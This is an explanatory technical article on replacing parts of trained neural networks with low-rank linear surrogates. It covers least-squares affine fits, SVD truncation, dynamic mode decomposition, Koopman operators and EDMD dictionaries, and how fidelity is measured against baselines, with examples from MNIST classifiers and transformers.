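# Replacing part of a neural network with a low-rank linear operator: fidelity, choice of rank, and what the replacement explains

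## What is replaced, and the mathematics needed to follow it

A low-rank linear surrogate is a small matrix that replaces part of a trained neural network. Researchers build one by recording that part's inputs and outputs, fitting a linear map to them, and keeping only a few of the directions along which the map acts. If the network still works with the matrix in place, they have a network that uses fewer computing resources and possibly a clue to how the original works. The saving is easy to check, but it takes more argument to establish what the replacement reveals about the original.

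### Layers, activations and segments

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a vector $x$ and computes $\sigma(Wx+b)$. Training sets the entries of the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, while $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max\{0,x\}$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's activation at a layer is the vector it holds there for a given input.

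Everything nonlinear in such a network comes from $\sigma$. Without it, two successive layers merge into one:

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2).$$

The right-hand side is again an affine map, with one matrix and one constant. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) notes the standard assumption that this merger would be catastrophic for a language model. Replacing part of a trained model with an affine map tests that assumption.

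For example, in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images. An image enters as 784 numbers, passes through five intermediate layers of 20 numbers each, and leaves as 10 scores, one per digit. Only the last four intermediate layers apply a ReLU. The segment, the part that the surrogate replaces, runs from the activation at the first intermediate layer to the activation at the fifth, so it contains all the network's nonlinearity. For each image, the 20 numbers entering the segment and the 20 leaving it form a snapshot pair.

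The experimenters collected pairs from 58,052 images that the network had classified correctly, fitted one affine map to them and put it in place of the four layers. Accuracy on test images was then 79.71%, compared with 95.62% for the original network and about 10% for guessing, so the map reproduces much of what the four layers do, but not all of it. The map has 420 parameters, while the four layers had 1,680.

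Many of the larger experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one activation of $d$ numbers for each token. Its layers, which many papers call blocks, have two parts. Attention mixes information across positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one layer computes

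$$h=x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),\qquad x'=h+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h)),$$

where LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector. The feed-forward block is itself a small two-layer network, $\mathrm{FFN}(z)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1z+b_1)+b_2$. It widens the vector from $d$ to $4d$ coordinates, applies $\sigma$ (here the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU) and narrows the result to $d$ again. That takes about $8d^2$ weights, or 4.7 million in the smallest GPT-2, where $d$ is 768. A single $d$ by $d$ matrix has an eighth as many.

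The two plus signs before Attn and FFN are residual connections, so each part adds a correction to the vector that bypasses it. An experimenter can therefore choose how much to replace. Balogh replaces only the feed-forward block, as does Whipp (2026) in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, so $h$ is still added unchanged to the surrogate's output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) also covers replacing whole layers, including attention. A matrix that acts on one position at a time then cannot use the other positions that attention drew on. The choice of what to replace also affects scoring, because if the recorded output includes the residual term, it contains the input itself, and even a map that changes nothing may look like a good fit.

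### Recording and fitting

Whipp runs a frozen language model over WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a hook on one feed-forward block: a few lines of code that copy out the vectors passing through. Each token yields one snapshot pair $(x_i,y_i)$, and Whipp collects roughly 15,000 to 30,000 pairs per block. The model's own weights stay as they are. The fit consists in finding the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

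$$\sum_i\lVert y_i-Wx_i-b\rVert^2,$$

the total squared distance between the true outputs and the predicted ones. This least-squares problem has an exact solution. Subtract the means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ from the data, write the centred vectors as the columns of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and

$$W=YX^{+},\qquad b=\bar y-W\bar x.$$

Here $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, equal to $X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$ when that inverse exists. Balogh uses $X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$ instead, with $\lambda=0.01$, because directions in which the data hardly vary would otherwise make the solution unstable. Papers usually call the fitted map linear, although the constant $b$ makes it affine.

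How linear a segment appears depends on the activations that reach it as well as on its weights. Take a single ReLU, $\max\{0,x\}$. If the input $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best affine fit is $x/2+1/4$, which accounts for 80% of the variance of the output. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best affine fit is $x$, which is exact because the ReLU is linear on that range.

### Scoring the segment and scoring the network

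The 80% in that example is a value of R², the share of the output's variance that the surrogate predicts:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for $y_i$. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always outputs the mean has 0. Whipp computes it on the last 20% of the pairs, which the fit has not used; on such held-out data it can even be negative. The sums run over all coordinates of the output, so coordinates with a large variance count for most. In one early GPT-2 block, Whipp found a single output coordinate with about 100 times the median variance.

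That block also shows why the exact solution is worth computing. Its closed-form affine fit has an R² of 0.95. When Whipp trained the same kind of map by gradient descent, the R² was only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, which would have made a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear. Gradient descent took around 50,000 steps because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others (the ratio of largest to smallest variance is about 30 million).

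R² describes the segment's output. What happens to the network's answer is a separate measurement, which requires putting the surrogate into the otherwise unchanged network. The resulting loss is the swap cost. For a classifier it is a drop in accuracy, as in the MNIST example. For a language model it is usually a rise in perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr),$$

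where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $t_i$ that actually came next. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the right one among them, would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. The quantity inside the exponential is the average loss per token. If the surrogate raises that average by $\delta$, perplexity grows by a factor of $e^{\delta}$, so a 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to about 0.01 of extra loss. Balogh reports swap costs as percentages of this kind and Whipp as points of perplexity. Putting the affine map into the GPT-2 block with the R² of 0.95 cost 1.1 points.

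### The singular value decomposition

A fitted 768 by 768 matrix is smaller than the feed-forward block, but it may still be larger than necessary. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the tool for reducing its size.

Geometrically, a 2 by 2 matrix $A$ of full rank turns the unit circle into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2$. Two perpendicular input directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, end up on those axes, whose own directions are $u_1$ and $u_2$. In other words $Av_i=\sigma_iu_i$, and $\sigma_1$ is the most by which $A$ can stretch any vector. The same holds in any number of dimensions, for square and rectangular matrices alike. Algebraically,

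$$A=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots+\sigma_ru_rv_r^{\top}.$$

The columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the output directions, the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the input directions, and the diagonal entries $\sigma_i$ of $\Sigma$ are the singular values. Each term on the right takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and points the result along $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number $r$ of nonzero singular values.

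The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works through the case

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\top}A=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^{\top}A$. Those eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so $\sigma_1=\sqrt{45}\approx6.71$ and $\sigma_2=\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The input directions are $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$; the output directions are $u_1=(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u_2=(-3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. Written as a sum of two rank-one pieces,

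$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dropping the second piece leaves a matrix of rank one. Its squared entries add up to 45, which is 90% of the total of 50 for $A$.

No other matrix of rank one comes closer to $A$. This is a case of the theorem that Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, proved for use in the statistics of mental tests. They measured the distance between two matrices by the Frobenius norm of their difference, $\lVert M\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}$. In that norm the best approximation of rank $k$ is the sum $A_k$ of the first $k$ pieces, with an error of

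$$\lVert A-A_k\rVert_F^2=\sigma_{k+1}^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2.$$

The solution is unique unless $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$ are equal. The truncated sum is also optimal in the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. The error in that norm is $\sigma_{k+1}$, the first singular value left out (Cook, 2018, *Optimal low-rank matrix approximation*).

A low-rank matrix takes little storage, since an $m$ by $n$ matrix of rank $k$ can be stored as two thin factors with $k(m+n)$ numbers in total. *Variance Is Not Importance* replaces the whole last layer of Mistral 7B, a language model with activations of 4,096 numbers, with a map of rank 773. The map has 6.3 million parameters, compared with 218 million for the layer, and the replacement raised perplexity on held-out text by 1.71.

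Eckart and Young gave every entry of the matrix equal weight, regardless of which inputs occur. If all the activations reaching the 2 by 2 matrix above lay along $v_2$, the best rank-one approximation would always output zero, while the discarded piece would reproduce the matrix's output exactly. Reduced-rank regression avoids this failure because it weights directions by the data.

### Where the method comes from

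Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics, fits one linear operator to snapshot pairs and analyses its spectrum. Schmid (2010), in *Dynamic mode decomposition of numerical and experimental data*, applied it to simulated and measured flows, including the wake behind a flexible membrane and a jet passing between two cylinders. Schmid and Sesterhenn had presented the method in a 2008 conference talk of the same title. It was attractive because it needed only the flow fields. Earlier techniques needed an underlying model equation, which an experimenter may not have.

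Fluids do not obey linear laws, so the meaning of a fitted linear operator's eigenvalues was unclear. *Spectral analysis of nonlinear flows* (Rowley, Mezić and colleagues, 2009) interpreted DMD as approximating the spectrum of the Koopman operator, a linear operator that acts on functions of the system's state. In the paper's simulation of a jet entering a cross-stream, DMD identified the flow's main oscillations and the spatial pattern of each. *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) extended DMD by applying a dictionary, a fixed list of functions such as polynomials, to each snapshot before the least-squares fit. Sugishita and colleagues applied this extended form to neural networks, treating the passage from one layer to a later one as a step in time.

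The original algorithm took a time series as input. Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, redefined it for any set of pairs, with the operator $A=YX^{+}$, the same formula as in the fit above apart from the centring. That generality is necessary here because a network's activations for different images do not form a time series. They also proved that if the input snapshots are linearly independent, the fitted operator reproduces every output exactly, even when the process behind the data is nonlinear. A perfect fit to 500 such snapshots of 768 numbers each is therefore guaranteed and gives no information about the segment, so the operator has to be tested on held-out data.

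A fluid flow obeys the same law at every instant, so its operator acts repeatedly, and the operator's eigenvalues give rates of growth and frequencies of oscillation. A network applies a segment only once, so it matters how far the map stretches each input direction in a single application. Singular values measure this stretching, but eigenvalues can miss it entirely. The same textbook chapter gives a 4 by 4 matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero and whose nonzero singular values are 3, 2 and 1. Sugishita and colleagues therefore truncate their fitted matrix by SVD.

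They also interpret the shortening, writing that if a small number of singular values gives good performance, "only restricted features are enough to explain the information processing" in the network. Whether that follows depends on how good the copy is, how small it can be, and what a small, good copy shows about the original.

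## What "linear" means when the segment is nonlinear

One of the surrogates that Sugishita and colleagues put into their MNIST network outperformed the affine map, reaching an accuracy of 96.01%, slightly more than the original network's 95.62%. Like the affine map, it consists of a single fitted matrix, but it applies that matrix to 1,771 functions of the 20 numbers that enter the segment, nearly all of them nonlinear, rather than to the 20 numbers themselves.

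Papers on this subject use "linear" for at least four constructions. In the table, $x$ is the activation entering the segment and $y$ the one leaving it.

| Surrogate | Form | Where the nonlinearity is |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map on raw activations | $y\approx Wx+b$ | Nowhere |
| Linear map on a dictionary | $y\approx A^{\top}\Phi(x)$ | In the functions $\Phi$, which the experimenter picks beforehand |
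| Linear map on delay coordinates | $y\approx C_0x_0+C_1x_1+\dots+C_hx_h$ | In whatever process produces the successive states $x_0,\dots,x_h$ |
| Linear map in a learned latent space | $y\approx \mathrm{Dec}(K\,\mathrm{Enc}(x))$ | In the encoder and decoder, which are neural networks |

Only the affine map tests whether the segment itself is close to linear. The other three can fit much better, but they do so by applying nonlinear operations before or after the matrix. All four differ from the Jacobian, the matrix most readers will associate with linearising a function.

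### One matrix per input, or one for all of them

The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a segment $f$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives at the input $x$. It predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,\delta.$$

For a single layer $\sigma(Wx+b)$, the Jacobian at $x$ is $J=DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the derivative of $\sigma$ for each unit at that input. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) derives this from the chain rule. With a ReLU, these derivatives are 1 for the units that are switched on and 0 for the rest, so the Jacobian changes if another input switches on different units.

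A fitted affine map has one slope for the whole distribution of inputs. In the earlier example of a single ReLU, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. The best affine fit has a slope of 1/2, which the ReLU does not have at any point. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) calls the fitted slope a "statistical compromise". The fit minimizes the average squared error on that distribution, but this does not guarantee a small error on any particular input.

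The two kinds of matrix are related through averaging. In one dimension, if the inputs have a density $p$ that falls off fast enough, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]=\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx=-\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx.$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, $p'(x)=-(x-\mu)\,p(x)/s^2$, so the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)/s^2$, the least-squares slope. Yan and colleagues use the same argument in many dimensions to show that, for Gaussian inputs, the average Jacobian equals the fitted matrix $W$ exactly.

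For inputs that aren't Gaussian, the average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ. If the inputs to a ReLU are spread evenly between −1 and 3, the average derivative is 0.75 and the least-squares slope is 27/32, or about 0.84. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also warn that an average Jacobian, and especially its singular values, may not behave like any of the Jacobians that were averaged. For example, the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ both have rank one, but their average is half the identity, which has rank two. The number of directions that matter at one input can therefore differ from the number that matter across a dataset.

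A Jacobian is computed at one input, and how far from that input it stays accurate has to be measured. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a test of 46 Jacobians of transformer layers that added multiples of a vector to the layer's input. The error was consistently around 5% for multiples smaller than 0.1.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) makes a model linear for one text at a time by holding some of its factors fixed at the values they take for that text. For example, the activation function Swish is $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, and fixing the sigmoid factor leaves only multiplication by a constant. Golden treated the attention weights and the normalisation in the same way. The resulting matrices reproduce the output vector of models such as Llama 3 with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, but only for the text they were computed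 from, and not even for its close neighbours.

Matching the output exactly at one input is a weak requirement, because for any nonzero $x$ with output $y$, the rank-one matrix $yx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ meets it. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own weights, but they are not surrogates, since a surrogate has to keep its matrix fixed and still work on inputs that were not used to fit it.

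### The Koopman operator

When even the best affine map approximates the segment poorly, one remedy is to keep the fit linear but add nonlinear functions of the input as features. The theory behind this goes back to the 1930s, when Bernard Koopman proposed studying a system through functions of its state.

Let $F$ be the rule that carries a state $x$ to the next one. An observable is any function $g$ that assigns a number to each state, such as one coordinate, its square, or a product of two coordinates. The Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ turns an observable into another observable, the value that $g$ will have one step later:

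$$(\mathcal K g)(x)=g(F(x)).$$

The Koopman operator is linear because applying it to $ag+bh$ gives $a\,g(F(x))+b\,h(F(x))$. This holds for any $F$, however nonlinear, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that its Koopman operator is linear. The drawback of this generality is that the operator acts on a space of functions with infinitely many dimensions.

In favourable cases a few functions are enough. Consider the rule

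$$x_1\mapsto 0.9\,x_1,\qquad x_2\mapsto 0.4\,x_2+x_1^2,$$

which is nonlinear because of the square. Now track $x_1^2$ as a third quantity. Its next value is $0.81\,x_1^2$, so a 3 by 3 matrix carries the list $(x_1,x_2,x_1^2)$ forward exactly. The functions that one can build from this list by addition and scaling form an invariant space, meaning that the Koopman operator never leads out of it.

*Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) explains that a finite dictionary of functions generally does not span an invariant space, in which case a matrix can only approximate the operator. It measures the approximation error by the worst relative error over all functions in the span. For a system much like the one above, with a sine added, the dictionary $\{1,x_1,x_2,x_1^2\}$ has a worst error of 4.8%. Adding $x_2^2$ raises it to 82.3%, because the matrix must then also predict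 the future of $x_2^2$, and the dictionary lacks the terms to do so.

### Extended DMD, step by step

Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) estimates a finite matrix for the operator from $M$ snapshot pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ of activations, where each activation has $D$ coordinates. It uses a dictionary of $L$ functions, whose values at $x$ form the column vector $\Phi(x)$.

1. Lift the data. Applying the dictionary to every input gives an $M$ by $L$ matrix $\Phi(X)$, with one row per pair. The outputs give $\Phi(Y)$ in the same way.

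2. Fit the operator. The aim is an $L$ by $L$ matrix $K$ with $\Phi(y_i)\approx K^{\top}\Phi(x_i)$ for all pairs. Minimising $\lVert\Phi(Y)-\Phi(X)K\rVert_F^2$ means setting its derivative to zero, which gives $\Phi(X)^{\top}\Phi(X)\,K=\Phi(X)^{\top}\Phi(Y)$. The solution is

$$K=\Phi(X)^{\dagger}\,\Phi(Y),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse.

3. Find the way back. The next layer of the network expects an activation, not a list of dictionary values. So one needs an $L$ by $D$ matrix $B$ with $B^{\top}\Phi(x)=x$. If the dictionary includes the coordinates themselves, $B$ just picks them out.

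4. Combine the two. Since $y=B^{\top}\Phi(y)\approx B^{\top}K^{\top}\Phi(x)$, the surrogate is

$$y\approx A^{\top}\Phi(x),\qquad A=KB.$$

The matrix $A$ has $L$ rows and $D$ columns, and it is the one that Sugishita and colleagues later shorten by SVD.

The single ReLU shows all of this on a small scale. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the dictionary $\{1,x,x^2\}$, a large sample leads to

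$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&3/32&0\\0&1/2&3/8\\0&15/32&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}3/32\\1/2\\15/32\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of $K$ predicts one dictionary function of the output. $B$ selects the middle column, so the surrogate is $3/32+x/2+15x^2/32$. It accounts for 98.75% of the variance of the ReLU's output, compared with 80% for the affine fit.

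Most of $K$ is unnecessary here. Because $\Phi(Y)B$ is the matrix $Y$ of recorded outputs, now with one row per pair, $A$ equals $\Phi(X)^{\dagger}Y$. This is an ordinary least-squares regression of the output on the dictionary functions. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2014) likewise describes EDMD as a regression procedure. The other columns of $K$ matter only when $K$ is applied repeatedly, and then the missing invariance introduces error. Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but applying the $K$ above twice gives $9/64+109x/256+15x^2/32$, which differs from the result of applying it once and approximates ReLU less accurately.

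In a simulated oscillator, Mezić and colleagues also found that, of three dictionaries, polynomials had the lowest average error one step ahead but gave poor long-term predictions. A network runs its segment once, so only the one-step prediction matters for the replacement. Adding functions to the dictionary cannot worsen the fit to the recorded pairs, but it can increase the error on held-out inputs.

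If the dictionary contains only the constant 1 and the coordinates, EDMD reduces to the affine fit. Williams and colleagues prove the corresponding result without the constant, where EDMD reduces to plain DMD. If the dictionary for the ReLU contains $\max\{0,x\}$, the fit is perfect, because $A$ only has to select that function. Similarly, every feed-forward block in a transformer, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1z+b_1)+b_2$, is linear in the $4d$ functions $\sigma(W_1z+b_1)$ and a constant. There is always some dictionary on which a segment is exactly linear, so finding one is no evidence about the segment unless the dictionary is small and the experimenter chose it without looking at the segment's weights.

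### Four ReLU layers, five dictionaries

The MNIST experiment of Sugishita and colleagues fits that description in part. They chose a segment that begins and ends with 20 numbers because EDMD, as usually stated, applies the same dictionary to both ends. (The regression form shows that this is a convenience, since only the input needs lifting.)

They tried two kinds of dictionary. One contains all monomials (products of coordinates, such as $x_3^2x_7$) up to a given total degree. The other contains the coordinates and Gaussian radial basis functions, $\exp(-0.001\,\lVert x-c\rVert^2)$, which peak at a centre $c$ and decline with distance from it. They drew the centres at random from the recorded inputs. They then put each fitted surrogate into the network and tested it on 10,000 images. In the table, a surrogate's size is the number of entries in $A$, and the original's size is its number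 of weights and biases.

| In place of the four layers | Functions | Size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monomials up to degree 1 (the affine map) | 21 | 420 | 79.71% |
| Monomials up to degree 2 | 231 | 4,620 | 93.54% |
| Radial basis functions | 231 | 4,620 | 94.69% |
| Monomials up to degree 3 | 1,771 | 35,420 | 95.67% |
| Radial basis functions | 1,771 | 35,420 | 96.01% |
| Nothing (the original layers) | – | 1,680 | 95.62% |

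Adding squares and pairwise products to the affine map shrinks the accuracy gap to the original network from 15.9 points to 2.1. Nobody tailored these monomials to the network, so the improvement shows that, on handwritten digits, most of what the affine map misses that matters for classification is second-order. The segment is therefore mildly nonlinear rather than linear. The most accurate surrogate is also larger than the layers it replaces, with 21 times as many fitted numbers, not counting the centres of its basis functions.

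A perfect copy of the original network would also score 95.62%. The surrogate scores higher, so it must give a different answer from the original on at least 39 of the 10,000 images. How often the two networks agree has to be measured separately from their accuracy.

In a preliminary test, the experimenters had used far larger dictionaries, limiting the power of each coordinate separately instead of the total degree. Powers of up to 2 already give $3^{20}$ functions, about 3.5 billion. With powers of up to 4, the matrix $K$ would fill $7.2\times10^{19}$ gigabytes. They reduced this to about 1.5 gigabytes with the tensor-train format, which stores a huge array as a chain of small ones. They fitted the matrices to 10,000 pairs, measured the error on 100 test points, and concluded that powers of up to 3 were roughly sufficient.

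That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a product of 20 coordinates, each cubed, has degree 60. The experimenters point out that such dictionaries contain high-order terms. The table is better evidence for restricted nonlinearity, because its monomials have a total degree of at most 2 or 3.

### Delay coordinates, and a history made to order

A different way to enlarge the state is to add its past. Suppose that someone measures a swinging quantity $x_k=\sin(\omega k)$ at regular intervals. One measurement does not determine the next, because the quantity may be rising or falling. Two do, and through a linear rule:

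$$x_{k+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_k-x_{k-1}.$$

The stacked values $(x_k,x_{k-1})$ are delay coordinates. Using them avoids having to choose a dictionary. The only setting is the delay $h$, which determines how many past values to stack.

A single layer of a network has no sequence of earlier states to model, so Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, created one. They inserted ten new layers, each a matrix followed by a ReLU, in front of the layer they wanted to replace. They froze the original network and trained only the new layers, keeping the output of the original layer unchanged. Each input then passes through 12 successive states: the one before the inserted layers, the outputs of those ten layers, and the output of the original layer. Where the original layer is narrower than its input, they padded its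 output with the value −1 to keep all states the same length. They stacked the states with a delay of $h=10$ and fitted a DMD model, which predicted the last state from the eleven before it.

Their first test was a small classifier with layers of 2, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 numbers. It decides in which half of a yin-yang symbol a point lies, and it was right for 98.4% of 1,000 points. The accuracy after the replacement depended strongly on the layer:

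| Replaced layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.4% |
| First hidden layer (8 to 6) | 91.3% |
| Second hidden layer (6 to 4) | 75.8% |
| Third hidden layer (4 to 3) | 97.3% |

Guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so replacing the second layer removed roughly half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. On an MNIST classifier that was 97.20% accurate, the best settings gave 92.04%, 94.81% and 95.80% for the first, second and third hidden layers. Aswani and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop reflects the complexity of the layer's transformation, but they say poorly chosen settings may also be responsible.

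The long delay was essential. With $h=1$, which means no stacking at all, replacing the last hidden layer of the MNIST network brought accuracy down to 28.22%, compared with 95.80% for $h=10$. For the first hidden layer the figures were 66.66% and 92.04%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 63.53% and 90.21% for the same settings, which indicates how much the results vary.)

It is hard to judge from these numbers how linear the original layer was. The model with $h=10$ takes eleven activations as input, ten of them from the inserted layers, so the hybrid network computes ten ReLU layers to replace one. Training required only that the final output stay the same, so the inserted layers could have learned much of the original layer's nonlinear transformation. A linear map could then approximate the last step easily even if the original layer was strongly nonlinear. The experiment shows only that a linear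 map can predict the layer's output from the states of a trained nonlinear network placed in front of it.

The poor results for $h=1$ are also inconclusive, because DMD fits a single operator to all eleven steps of the sequence, ten of which belong to inserted layers. The accuracy of 28.22% measures how badly one matrix fits all eleven steps, so it doesn't show how well the best matrix for the last step would do.

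The same doubt affects the comparison between layers. Each layer had its own set of inserted layers in front of it, so the 75.8% could as easily reflect an awkward sequence of states as a complex second layer. A plain affine fit, like the one Balogh makes for each feed-forward block of a transformer, would be a direct test because it needs no inserted layers.

### A dictionary that is itself a trained network

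If a neural network learns the lifting, there is no need to choose a dictionary or invent a history. In a Koopman autoencoder, an encoder turns the activation into a latent vector, a matrix $K$ moves that vector forward, and a decoder turns the result back into an activation. Training adjusts all three together. Mezić and colleagues describe a prediction loss, $\lVert\mathrm{Enc}(y)-K\,\mathrm{Enc}(x)\rVert^2$, that pushes the latent vectors towards linear behaviour. An encoder that outputs zero for everything would minimise this loss, so a reconstruction loss, $\lVert\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))-x\rVert^2$, is added to rule that solution out. A further loss penalises errors that build up over many steps.

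*Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) applied the idea to trained classifiers and no longer needed inserted layers. The surrogate predicts the activation just before the output layer from the activation after the first layer. On MNIST, its accuracy was 98.53%, compared with 99.03% for the original network. On the yin-yang task, this time with three classes, its accuracy was 98.75%, compared with 99.31% for the original.

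These losses are small for replacing nearly the whole network, but they depend on a nonlinear encoder and decoder as well as the matrix $K$. In the MNIST surrogate, the encoder widens the activation from 784 numbers to 1,000, applies a nonlinear function and then produces a latent vector of 800. It has about 1.6 million weights, compared with 640,000 in $K$, and the decoder mirrors it. Unlike a list of monomials, such an encoder is fitted to the segment under study, so its success is much weaker evidence of mild nonlinearity than the quadratic dictionary's success.

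The construction offers a convenient place to intervene. Aswani and Jabari edited $K$ so that the surrogate would stop classifying one digit correctly. They redirected the fours to where the nines go, and the surrogate's accuracy on fours fell from 98.29% to zero without harm to its accuracy on the other digits. The edit worked less well on the yin-yang task, where the classes form looser clusters. Both edits changed the surrogate but not the original classifier. Applying the result to the classifier would require knowing that the two process a four in the same way, and similar accuracies do not establish that.

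## Fidelity: agreement with what, and measured how

Accuracy measures how often a network's answers match the correct labels, so it is a poor measure of how often two networks agree with each other. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, Sugishita and colleagues' original network makes 438 mistakes and their most accurate surrogate makes 399. The two could disagree on as few as 39 images or as many as 837, depending on how many mistakes they share.

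Anyone who calls a surrogate faithful therefore has to specify what it should match. The table lists four possible targets. Each needs a measure and a baseline, which is a trivial replacement that a good surrogate has to beat.

| Target | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The segment's activations | R² on held-out inputs | Always predicting the mean; copying the input unchanged |
| The network's output distribution | KL divergence | Deleting the segment |
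| The network's final decision | Flip rate | Deleting the segment |
| The truth about the task | Accuracy, perplexity, or R² against the true values | Deleting the segment; a simple model fitted directly to the task |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities $p$ that the original network gives to the possible answers with the probabilities $q$ that it gives once the surrogate is in place:

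$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence between the output distributions of the original network and the surrogate is zero if the two are identical. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the most probable answer changes. If the original gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a surrogate that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.31 but keeps the same most probable answer. A surrogate that gives them 0.45 and 0.55 has a divergence of 0.05 but changes the most probable answer. If the second answer is correct, this flip raises accuracy.

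*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, classes accuracy and perplexity as capability metrics, and KL divergence and flips as distance metrics. Perplexity belongs with accuracy because it scores a model against the text that came next. If that text were sampled from the original model's distribution, the expected rise in loss per token would equal the KL divergence. Real text is not such a sample, so a surrogate can change the output distribution without raising perplexity.

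### What the baselines reveal

R² measures improvement over always predicting the mean, which scores 0. That baseline is too easy to beat if most of the variance lies in one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the rebuilt activations explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The variance outside that direction was only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it barely lowered the overall score. The same can happen with a linear surrogate, so it helps to also compute R² with the dominant direction removed.

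If the segment includes a residual connection, a fitted map should be compared with simply copying the input. If a layer adds a correction with mean zero and 5% of the output's variance, copying the input has an R² of 0.95, and a fitted map with an R² of 0.96 has captured only a fifth of the correction's variance. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports linearity scores close to 1 for the layers of every transformer decoder it tested, but much lower scores after subtracting the input. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) compares copying with fitted maps between layers. In BERT, an early Google language model, copying fails completely between most layers, so the fitted map's advantage there can't come from the residual connection alone.

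For whole layers with a residual connection, copying the input to the output is the same as deleting the layer. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) replaced the last layer of DeiT-S, an image classifier, with a fitted linear map, and accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs fell from 73.85% to 73.78%. Deleting the layer lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points, so the layer contributes too little to this task for the experiment to show much about whether its contribution is linear. When they replaced the last two layers, accuracy fell by 3.84 points with the map and 5.44 points with deletion, so the map recovered less than a third of the accuracy that deletion lost.

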